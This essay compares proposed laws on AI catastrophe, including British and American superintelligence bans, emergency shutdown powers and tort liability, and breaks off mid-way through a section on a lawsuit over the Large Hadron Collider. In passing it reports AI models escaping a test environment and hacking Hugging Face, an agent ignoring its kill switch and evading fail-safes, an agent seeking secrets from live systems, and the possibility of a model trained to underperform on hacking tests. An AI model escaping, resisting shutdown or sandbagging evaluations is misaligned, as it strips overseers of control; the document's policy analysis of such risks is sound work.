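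- **Skills** are abilities whose growth people would reasonably regard as a sign that superintelligence is near. The Home Secretary must list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.
- **Accelerants** are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research.

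The draft regulates resources mainly by requiring record-keeping. A cloud-computing company that the minister designates would have to record who its customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, if it knows, what they want it for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the Act.

A model has a precursor skill only if it can exercise the skill "independently", with no more than nominal human involvement. The definition therefore excludes a hacking tool that needs an expert to direct every step, but it includes a model that can hack alone even if its owner always supervises it, so the draft avoids the gap in SB 53's clause on cyberattacks. Another precursor skill, acquiring money, may already be fairly common. It means being able to earn enough to obtain "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", and a trading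 program that adapts to the market and runs with little supervision might qualify.

The offences apply only to activities carried out at least substantially in the United Kingdom, so the ban would not cover a model built entirely in California. To compensate, the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold at least one ministerial meeting on it every six months.

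### Life imprisonment for recklessness

Under the draft, anyone who intentionally develops a superintelligence, or facilitates its development, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and equipment involved, and normally destroy them.

In the draft, "facilitate" has a wide meaning that includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. Suppose a security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can repair the weak points. The same model could break in without permission, so on the plain wording the company has intentionally facilitated superintelligence, whatever it was trying to build. The draft says explicitly that good intentions are no defence.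 It also binds the Crown, so the intelligence services would have no exemption for their own tools.

The recklessness offence is meant for people who develop or facilitate a superintelligence by accident. A prosecutor would have to prove that there was a substantial risk of this happening, and that the defendant ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. Two clauses make the prosecutor's task much easier. The court must presume a substantial risk if the defendant's work produced, or was materially connected with, a material improvement in a precursor skill. Proof that the defendant broke an official safety requirement connected with that risk is also enough to prove recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

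For example, a London company might train a model to write better software. Because programming and hacking require many of the same abilities, the new version might solve six out of 100 hacking exercises where the old one solved two. The draft defines an improvement as material if a qualified expert would consider it a meaningful increase, and an expert might well consider a tripled score meaningful. If so, the court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of helping to create a machine that could defeat the British state. If the company had also failed to filter its training data as the regulations required, the prosecutor would have most of what a conviction requires.

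The skills test measures only improvement, so a rival whose model solved 90 exercises last year and solves 90 today would face no such presumption, though its model is far more dangerous. Measuring improvement makes some sense if the aim is to freeze the technology where it is, but it doesn't reliably identify the companies that endanger the public. The draft also doesn't set a baseline for a new model trained from scratch, which has no earlier score.

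Since the House of Lords' decision in *R v G* (2003), English courts have generally treated defendants as reckless only if they knew of the risk. The draft would also convict a developer who never thought about the risk but should have. This is severe for a crime that carries a life sentence, particularly when experts disagree about how superintelligence might arise.

ControlAI's draft Act includes provisions meant to soften its criminal liability. A court would have to consider how foreseeable the risk was, and a junior engineer's lack of authority would count in their favour at sentencing. An individual blamed for a company's offence would have a defence if they could show that they did not intend to contribute to it, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. People who reported accidents could get protection under a self-reporting scheme. However,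 the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme, while the Act would take effect after three, so developers might face prosecution for a time without it.

### The precautionary assessment

The most original part of the draft is a document called the precautionary assessment. Before the Home Secretary can tell developers what precautions to take, he or she must lay before Parliament a statement that explains:

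1. the threat models, or accounts of how the regulated work could lead to a material improvement in a precursor skill;
2. how each precaution would reduce the risk;
3. why the precautions together give a reasonable degree of assurance;
4. why they restrict no more than the threat models require.

The Home Secretary must review the assessment at least every six months, and whenever the regulations change substantially. Suppose the Home Secretary fears that models will learn to trick office workers into giving up their passwords, and orders developers to remove phishing manuals from training data. A critic could ask whether models would pick up the same tricks from ordinary emails, or whether companies that train staff to spot phishing would lose a useful tool. The Home Secretary would have to answer both points in public, and again as the technology changed.

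The precautionary assessment requires less than the judges did in the Benzene case or *Pfizer*, because the minister may rely on "evidence or reasoning". A well-argued account of how a disaster could happen might be enough, even if nobody had observed any part of it. This is probably unavoidable for a harm that has never happened. Requiring each step to be written down at least gives opponents and judges specific claims to challenge, which merely citing "potential catastrophic risks" would not.

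The assessment is disappointing mainly because it covers only the precautions, and breaking those carries a fine. The minister would never have to justify the ban on superintelligence, the four mandatory skills or the ban on automated research, although these lead to the life sentences. Parliament would not vote on the assessment, and the regulations that depend on it would become law unless either House rejected them.

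The minister would also have two faster powers. A suspension notice could stop an activity if the minister reasonably believed that somebody had broken the Act, or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction could stop a company that had broken no law, if the minister reasonably believed that a precursor skill in its system was approaching a level that threatened national security. The minister would have to state the evidence in the direction, which could last six months before renewal. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension notice. It provides no appeal against either measure, so a company would have to seek judicial review.

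### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, in the Senate as S. 5493. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. The sponsors cite incidents that summer in which AI systems escaped their developers' control (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

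The bill defines superintelligence in two alternative ways, by comparison with human abilities and by the power to take control from people. Descriptions of both definitions changed during September. The earliest is in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement. They reworded it in the press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Journalists then paraphrased it, including the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and ExecutiveGov in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

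| Account | Comparison with people | Power over people |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | matches or exceeds them across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so | can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate, 23 September | exceeds them "across most domains" | can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
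| Los Angeles Times | exceeds human cognitive ability | can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| ExecutiveGov | is superior in most domains | can threaten or displace the federal government |

A court would apply the statute rather than a press release, but the differences show how much a few words can change what a law covers. A model that works as well as a competent translator, accountant and programmer might "match" people across a broad range of tasks without exceeding them in most domains. The earlier phrase about easy modification would cover a model whose safeguards any user could remove. ExecutiveGov's "threaten" is a far lower threshold than overthrowing a government. None of the four accounts specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

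The vocabulary has since become more confusing, because the Trump administration's name for AI in general is now almost the same as the sponsors' name for what they want to ban. President Trump told the United Nations in September that American government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and added that he would encourage it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

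The bill also covers precursors to superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, as Del Schlangen reported in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one, and use inside a company would count as deployment. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking. The sponsors have also mentioned models that can subvert shutdown commands or develop biochemical weapons among the dangers they want the law to address.

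The American bill is stricter than the British draft about existing models. The British rules on skills would forbid developers from making a model materially better at hacking, while the American bill would forbid anyone from possessing a model that can hack. Under the American wording, a university with a capable open-weight model on its servers might have to delete it.

The ban would be permanent. A separate pause would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such a system. The sponsors' summaries give no end date for the pause, so its length would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department.

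People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which means they would have to dissolve, lose their charters and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have nevertheless endorsed the bill. One, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the sponsors that the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

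### Whether the bill would outlaw models already in use

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would make today's leading AI models illegal if its sponsors are right about them, although its title mentions only superintelligence. The sponsors say in their press release that AI models can already "automate research to build smarter AI" and get around restrictions to hack into computers, and the bill lists both traits.

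A company could dispute the facts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. Lawyers could argue for months about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But Schlangen points out that the bill also covers a model that can "automate" research, without a qualifier like "greatly".

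The sponsors reply that they intended this. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, and the new department would supervise their removal, so a company might be able to keep a model after making it safer. The sponsors also say they are holding companies to their promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if a system became too dangerous to operate, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023.

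This answers the complaint that the bill's scope is a mistake, but it also changes what the bill is about. Banning models that millions of people use would take away benefits they already have, while banning a machine that nobody has built would give up only future benefits, which are easy to doubt. Daniel Castro (2026), president of the technology think tank ITIF, objected on the day of the announcement that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. His objection has more force against a bill that covers current models than against the one the title suggests.

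Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations. Recklessness means disregarding a risk, and it is hard to judge the risk of crossing a line without knowing where the line is. An engineer who uses a model to cut a ten-day experiment to six days may not know whether she has "greatly" accelerated research, yet she could go to prison if a jury decided she had. An American court might also hold such a prohibition void for vagueness.

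His complaint that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" is less serious for the bill as written, which uses the term only once. Prosecutors could do without it because the trait about automating research covers much the same ground. But Casar now wants a law that would depend on the term. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, and he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which doesn't define the term.

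The British draft would give him a better start. It describes automated research by listing activities such as choosing hypotheses, designing training methods and running experiments. The ban applies if an AI system materially influences the aims or methods of the work, unless a person has approved them before each material stage. A company can understand that test and organise its work to pass it.

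The draft's definition of automated research can also be too easy to avoid. An engineer who clicked "approve" on a 200-page research plan without reading it would still count as having approved it, because this definition doesn't exclude "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, as the draft's definition of skills does. The listed research activities also include testing and validating AI systems, so the ban might have the serious side effect of stopping a laboratory from letting one model search another for dangerous behaviour.

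### What a precursor definition settles

The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons is a useful test of their approach. Governments control enriched uranium because it is a precursor of a bomb. Inspectors can measure enrichment as a percentage, and physicists know how much of the material a weapon needs, so governments can act without waiting for an explosion or arguing about what counts as one.

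Testers can measure some precursors to superintelligence fairly well. An official can watch a model break into a practice network without having to decide whether it could overthrow the state. The best argument for both bills is that banning such precursors improves on banning superintelligence alone, which might give a developer no warning until it was too late.

But nobody has an equivalent of the physics for superintelligence. Researchers can't say how good at hacking a model must become before superintelligence is near, or whether hacking has much to do with it. The American phrase "could lead to" is broad enough, on its own, to cover an ability as ordinary as a good memory. The British draft presumes that the listed skills pose a substantial risk and leaves the defendant to contest it. The two sets of sponsors also emphasise different signs. The Americans worry about models that subvert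 shutdown commands, which is not among the four mandatory British skills, while the British list includes making money. A superintelligence might also arise from some ability that neither group has thought of.

Lists of features are also easy to design around. From 1994 to 2004, American federal law banned many semi-automatic rifles partly on the basis of features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Manufacturers removed those features and went on selling similar rifles. An AI developer could train a model to do badly on an official test of hacking ability while leaving much of the underlying ability intact.

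Defining the danger by its precursors therefore only partly solves the problem of definition. It is still hard to decide how much of a precursor is too much, and whether that precursor really leads to what the legislature fears. These questions are easier than deciding whether a system is superintelligent, and rough answers may be good enough to choose which companies to inspect or which models to review before release, but they are much too rough to decide who goes to prison for life.

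The British draft would partly remedy this by letting the Home Secretary set official tests and thresholds for the precursor skills. The results would be evidence of a material improvement but would not be conclusive, so a developer could pass every test and still face prosecution. Parliament could make a pass conclusive, which would give developers a clear limit, but some would then train their models to stay just below it.

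## The case for broad powers to intervene in an emergency

Both superintelligence bills depend on their sponsors having picked the right warning signs. Advocates of emergency powers doubt that anyone can do this reliably. No legislator in 1935 could have listed ozone depletion among the dangers of refrigerators, and the worst thing an AI system could do may be just as hard to foresee. These advocates would let a minister or agency act when a danger appears, whatever its cause, and would control the power through procedural rules, such as a deadline for reporting to Parliament, an expiry date or a right to go to court.

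Firefighters in England and Wales already have a power like this. Under the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004, an authorised firefighter who reasonably believes that a fire has broken out, or is about to, may do anything they reasonably believe necessary to prevent it or put it out, including breaking into a building. Parliament did not have to list the causes of fire. People accept this power easily because everyone can recognise a fire and firefighters gain nothing by inventing one. An AI emergency may be harder to recognise, and a government might have reasons to exaggerate it.

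### How British law already defines an emergency

Britain also has a general emergency law, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. A threat to human welfare must involve death, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of essential supplies, communications, transport or health services.

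The Act lists effects rather than causes, so it can cover a danger that nobody foresaw. An AI system that cut off a city's electricity would qualify, although few legislators were thinking about AI in 2004.

In an emergency, ministers can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including confiscating property and banning specified activities. They could presumably use this power to switch off a data centre. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate to the emergency, and existing law must be too slow or possibly too weak. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most. They also lapse seven days after a minister lays them before Parliament, unless both Houses approve them.

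Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They relied on a new Coronavirus Act and on a 1984 public-health law that allowed urgent regulations to stay in force for 28 days before Parliament voted. Strict safeguards in one statute achieve little if a minister can do the same thing under another with weaker safeguards, and a law creating a new power over AI could become that weaker alternative.

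### What new clause 12 would have allowed

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update British security rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Alex Sobel, who later introduced the superintelligence bill, proposed adding an emergency power to the cyber security bill. His new clause 12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), had the support of seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru member and one independent.

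The clause would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre runs. The minister could use the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency", which requires reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. There is a security or operational compromise to at least one relevant network or information system.
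2. An AI system run from a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system acted autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk".

Sobel defined a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Unlike California's SB 53, the clause gives no number of deaths or amount of money.

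Suppose several electricity companies use an AI agent to maintain their computers, and engineers are locked out of the control systems. Officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent caused the lockout and a 20 per cent chance that the lockout will black out a city. The clause sets a separate test for each estimate, so it does not require officials to combine them into the chance of a blackout caused by the agent, which is only 12 per cent if the estimates are independent. There must be reasonable grounds to blame the agent, which 60 per cent probably satisfies, and a blackout must be reasonably likely. Lawyers could argue about whether 20 per cent is enough, though a court that followed the reasoning in *Ethyl* would accept a lower probability for a graver harm.

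After directing a shutdown, the minister would have to report the direction and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. But Parliament would not have to vote on the direction, which would have no expiry date.

The clause would also have required data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to comply with a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's instructions and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

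These preparations may matter more than the definition of an emergency. If a malicious program doubles its number of copies every ten minutes, one copy becomes 4,096 in two hours. A minister who spends that time finding the operator's telephone number will lose much of the benefit of the power to intervene.

The clause's court procedure doesn't clearly cover the original shutdown direction. Failing to meet the preparation requirements would be an offence, and a minister who reasonably believed that somebody had committed it, or might be about to, could close premises or turn off systems. The operator would then receive written reasons and could apply to the High Court, which could cancel these enforcement measures or order compensation. But an operator who obeyed a shutdown direction at once would apparently have to seek judicial review, in which judges usually examine whether a decision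 was lawful rather than whether it was right.

| | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | New clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | listed effects from almost any cause, including an emergency about to occur | an existing compromise of a network, involving AI, that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Evidence standard | the person making the regulations is "satisfied" that the conditions are met | "reasonable grounds to believe" |
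| Proportionality | required | not mentioned |
| Parliament | both Houses must approve within seven days of laying | report within seven days, followed by a debate |
| Expiry | 30 days at most | none |

The missing proportionality requirement could matter because one data centre may host a dangerous AI system alongside a hospital's records and a bank's payments. Closing the building could cause some of the disruption the minister wants to prevent. British courts would probably still test such an order for proportionality under human-rights law, but the operator would have to bring a case first.

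The trigger is also surprisingly narrow for a power meant to deal with the unforeseen. It would not cover an AI system that helped somebody make a deadly virus, because no network would have been compromised. The clause also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, which leaves a serious gap for models still in testing. In 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

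### A power to investigate

The bill left the Commons on 16 June without Sobel's clause. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed his own version of the last-resort power. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) also includes a proposal from him and Baroness Kidron to find out whether the bill's rules on digital services applied to language models and AI agents. A later list includes another of his clauses, which would have given the government's AI Security Institute powers to set standards, inspect companies and enforce the rules.

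The government refused the last-resort power in September, but it did not rule out intervention. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. The bill already had a part on directions for national security purposes, as an amendment quoted in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows. Even with that part in place, the best reason for a separate AI power is probably preparation, since a general power to give directions does not ensure that anybody has installed an off switch or practised using it.

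On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs the government was considering how the bill could better protect against loss of control. In his statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he suggested finding ways to identify and report near misses. He also said officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

The government tabled its own clause a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and then set the details through delegated legislation (binding rules made under a power in the Act).

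Critics of the clause describe its reach differently. Jack Miller, an executive at an AI security company, writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She says that if an energy company used an AI model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Both describe a power to investigate AI systems, and neither mentions a power to shut one down.

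Miller thinks the clause does too little. He points out that a company cannot lose oversight of an agent that it never oversaw. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister in the Commons for an example of an incident that the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her. When an agent at Miller's company tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, the company's defences stopped it, so there was no incident. Under the bill, companies would report such near misses voluntarily, if at all, although Narayan had raised the subject only weeks earlier.

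Smith thinks that the clause goes too far and that Parliament had too little time to examine it. Her second complaint is strong because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. Leaving the details to delegated legislation limits scrutiny further, since Parliament can normally only accept or reject such rules as a whole.

The Lords added the clause, and MPs debated the bill with it included. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have involved AI tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, published after that hearing, reports that the government still planned to pass the bill.

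### European powers over systems that follow the rules

The EU's AI Act lets national regulators act on dangers that its drafters missed. Under Article 79, they must evaluate an AI system if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, they can order the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days.

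Under Article 82, if a high-risk AI system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection", the regulator must require the company to remove the danger. For example, software that ranks hospital patients by urgency might meet every technical requirement, yet make nurses so confident in it that they stop checking on the patients it ranks last. The supplier could not defend itself by showing that it had followed the rules.

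The Act does not define "public interest protection". The phrase comes from a standard clause in EU product law that also applies to far simpler goods, so regulators have experience with the procedure, though not with applying it to AI. The European Commission must review each national measure and decide whether it is justified, which gives a company some protection against an overzealous regulator.

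But Article 82 covers only systems that the Act already classes as high-risk, a classification based mainly on how people use them. It lets regulators act on a fault that nobody foresaw, but only in a kind of product that the Act anticipated. An ordinary chatbot outside those classes could develop a dangerous ability without coming under Article 82.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, in four steps:

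- **Alert (Article 90).** A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU.
- **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents from the developer.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** It can test the model, or appoint experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code.
- **Measures (Article 93).** It can request changes to reduce the risk, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

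This sequence builds evidence before the Commission restricts a model, which answers some of the objections to acting on mere possibilities. It also takes time, so it suits a worrying new model better than an attack in progress. The words "concrete identifiable risk" suggest that the scientists must be able to say what they fear before they issue an alert, although the Commission can act without one.

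Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before it can request changes to reduce a risk. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawal, a far more drastic step, which need only be "necessary and appropriate" like any other measure. A court would probably insist on strong evidence anyway, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The powers in Articles 79, 82 and 90 to 93 have applied only since 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to judge them by.

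### The American kill switch bill

In the United States, the Hugging Face attack led to a more direct proposal. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require AI developers to maintain the technical capacity to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, according to *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (PYMNTS, 2026). The government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

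The duty to keep a working switch is probably the more valuable part of the bill. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to its kill switch, got past several fail-safes and stopped only after people intervened manually. An order from the Department of Homeland Security would not have helped if OpenAI's staff had been unable to carry it out.

The American bill places this duty on the developer, while Sobel's clause placed it on the data-centre operator. Developers know their models better and can cut off customers in many buildings at once. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal values that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot switch off. A data-centre operator could stop such a copy if it knew the copy was there.

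Luke O'Grady objects that compulsory kill switches would make AI systems less secure. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* (2026), he compares them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The chip scrambled telephone calls but let officials with legal authority recover the key. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the government's access, and the government later abandoned the project.

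The comparison is only partly convincing, because a back door into encrypted calls exposes secrets, while a stolen off switch lets a criminal stop a service. That could still be disastrous if hospitals or power stations depended on the service, so O'Grady is right to worry about critical infrastructure. A switch that officials could operate remotely would be an attractive target. If they instead had to telephone an engineer, who checked the order and turned off the machines by hand, the process would be slower but much harder to hijack.

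Under a bill Anthropic supports, independent evaluators would have to report a catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to take its evidence to a federal court in Washington, where a judge would decide whether to halt the model's release, according to Tom's Hardware. This seems reasonable for a model that is not yet on sale, since a few days' delay would do the public little harm. But it would be a poor way to stop an agent that was already attacking an electricity grid.

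### Dangerous systems in other countries

The main practical objection to a British shutdown power is that the most capable models come from the United States and China. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said in an interview reported in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that no single country could legislate the risks away. He also worried that compulsory testing might make Britain lose access to advanced models.

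Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK, and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. The UK had no general AI law, so such laws cannot explain all the delays. An unused emergency power would presumably deter developers less than a test that every model had to pass, although the cost of installing switches might lead some data-centre companies to build elsewhere.

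Britain could turn off a model running in a data centre in Slough but would need help to turn off one in Virginia. It could perhaps cut British customers off from the American model. That would protect a hospital whose own AI agent ran on the model and was malfunctioning, but it would not stop the model from attacking the hospital over the internet. An AI worm that copied itself between ordinary computers would be even harder to stop. Anthropic has warned that such a worm could spread without data centres.

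The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggests a more modest use for shutdown powers, which is to disconnect the target of an attack. The department took some services offline as a precaution, and benefit payments continued, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. It did not need to know where the attackers' AI tools were running, because disconnecting the target contains the damage wherever the attack comes from. Repairing the target beforehand is better still, and Narayan told MPs that AI had helped to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments.

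Supporters also see national powers as a step towards international ones. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Such an agreement would have little effect unless each government could order a shutdown on its own territory. An effective American power would matter most, because it would cover many of the companies whose systems Britain cannot reach.

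A shutdown also becomes more disruptive as a country comes to rely on foreign AI. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports the argument that British firms also need to reduce this reliance. A minister will hesitate to turn off a dangerous system if hospitals have no replacement for it. In June, MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a strategy on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

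### Whether wide powers invite misuse

Governments use broad powers in ways few people expected. In October 2008, the British Treasury froze the UK assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. The Act's wording allowed this, because its asset-freezing provisions cover anyone likely to harm the British economy. But Icelanders were furious that Britain had used a terrorism law against them.

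In this example, critics see a law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 being used against a bank in a friendly country. Supporters of broad powers can reply that Parliament had not foreseen the banking crisis, and that a narrower law would have left the Treasury unable to protect depositors' money.

Supporters of broad powers can also argue that refusing to create an emergency power does not stop governments from acting. Officials look for an existing power they can stretch to fit, as the US government did when it used export controls to make Anthropic restrict two models. A power designed for emergencies can at least come with suitable limits.

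This is a good argument only for a carefully drafted clause. An AI company might reasonably fear that a minister would threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated concession, such as access to its users' messages. Sobel's test would give the company some protection, because the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an actual compromise existed. A duty to publish reasons within seven days would also make it more embarrassing to invent an emergency.

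An expiry date protects companies only if someone other than the minister must approve an extension. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it ever since. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, but both Houses must approve them. Sobel's clause would have been considerably safer with the same rule. Seven days is long enough to contain most attacks, and a government that cannot persuade Parliament by then should probably have to turn the system back on.

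## The case for leaving unknown dangers to the courts

Some lawyers think a legislature needs neither a definition of catastrophe nor an emergency power, because courts already have general rules about dangerous conduct. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer, although no Act of Parliament dealt with that specific danger. A judge considers one activity at a time, with evidence from both sides. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to look for dangers that officials have missed.

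Weil (2024), a law professor at Touro University, applies this view to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil thinks tort law, which lets injured people sue for civil wrongs, should be the main way to govern AI. Three other writers had described it as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives.

### What a claimant has to prove

A farmer might fear that a new soil bacterium bred at the laboratory next door will escape and ruin crops across the county. The farmer could try several kinds of legal claim.

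Negligence means causing injury by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost $B$ was less than the probability of harm $P$ times the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

A laboratory should have bought a $100,000 filter if it would have removed a one-in-1,000 chance of $500 million in crop damage, because the expected loss was $500,000. A court can't make this comparison when nobody can estimate the probability. Harm that nobody has thought of isn't foreseeable, so a refrigerator maker in 1935 would not have been liable for damage to the ozone layer.

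Strict liability makes people pay for the harm certain activities cause, even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The activity must be "abnormally dangerous", meaning that it is uncommon and can create large risks however carefully it is done. The farmer would no longer have to argue about filters, but would still have to show that the bacterium could create large risks, and the experts may disagree about exactly that.

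Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a clean river. Uncertainty makes it hard to prove that the bacterium is interfering with such a right or soon will. A private claimant usually also has to show a different kind of harm from that suffered by the rest of the public.

These claims normally lead to damages after an injury. To stop the laboratory beforehand, the farmer needs an injunction. A federal court in the United States will grant a preliminary injunction only if irreparable harm is likely, and the farmer can show only that it is possible. Judges have sometimes granted injunctions more readily when lives were at stake. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, cites a 1946 appeal about coal mining that might have made railway tracks subside, in which the judges said a court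 "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But the danger to trains from subsiding ground was already well understood in that case.

Human-rights law puts a duty on the state rather than the laboratory. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government must take reasonable steps against a real and immediate risk to life that it knows about or ought to know about. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the gas about two years before the explosion. If no expert has warned of a danger, or most experts reject the warning, a claimant will struggle to show that officials ought to have known of the danger.

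### The lawsuit in Hawaii

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at close to the speed of light in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. In March 2008, a few months before the collider was due to start, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it.

They feared three disasters. The collisions might produce a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same substance. The collisions might also create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet. Or they might make a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and set off a runaway reaction.

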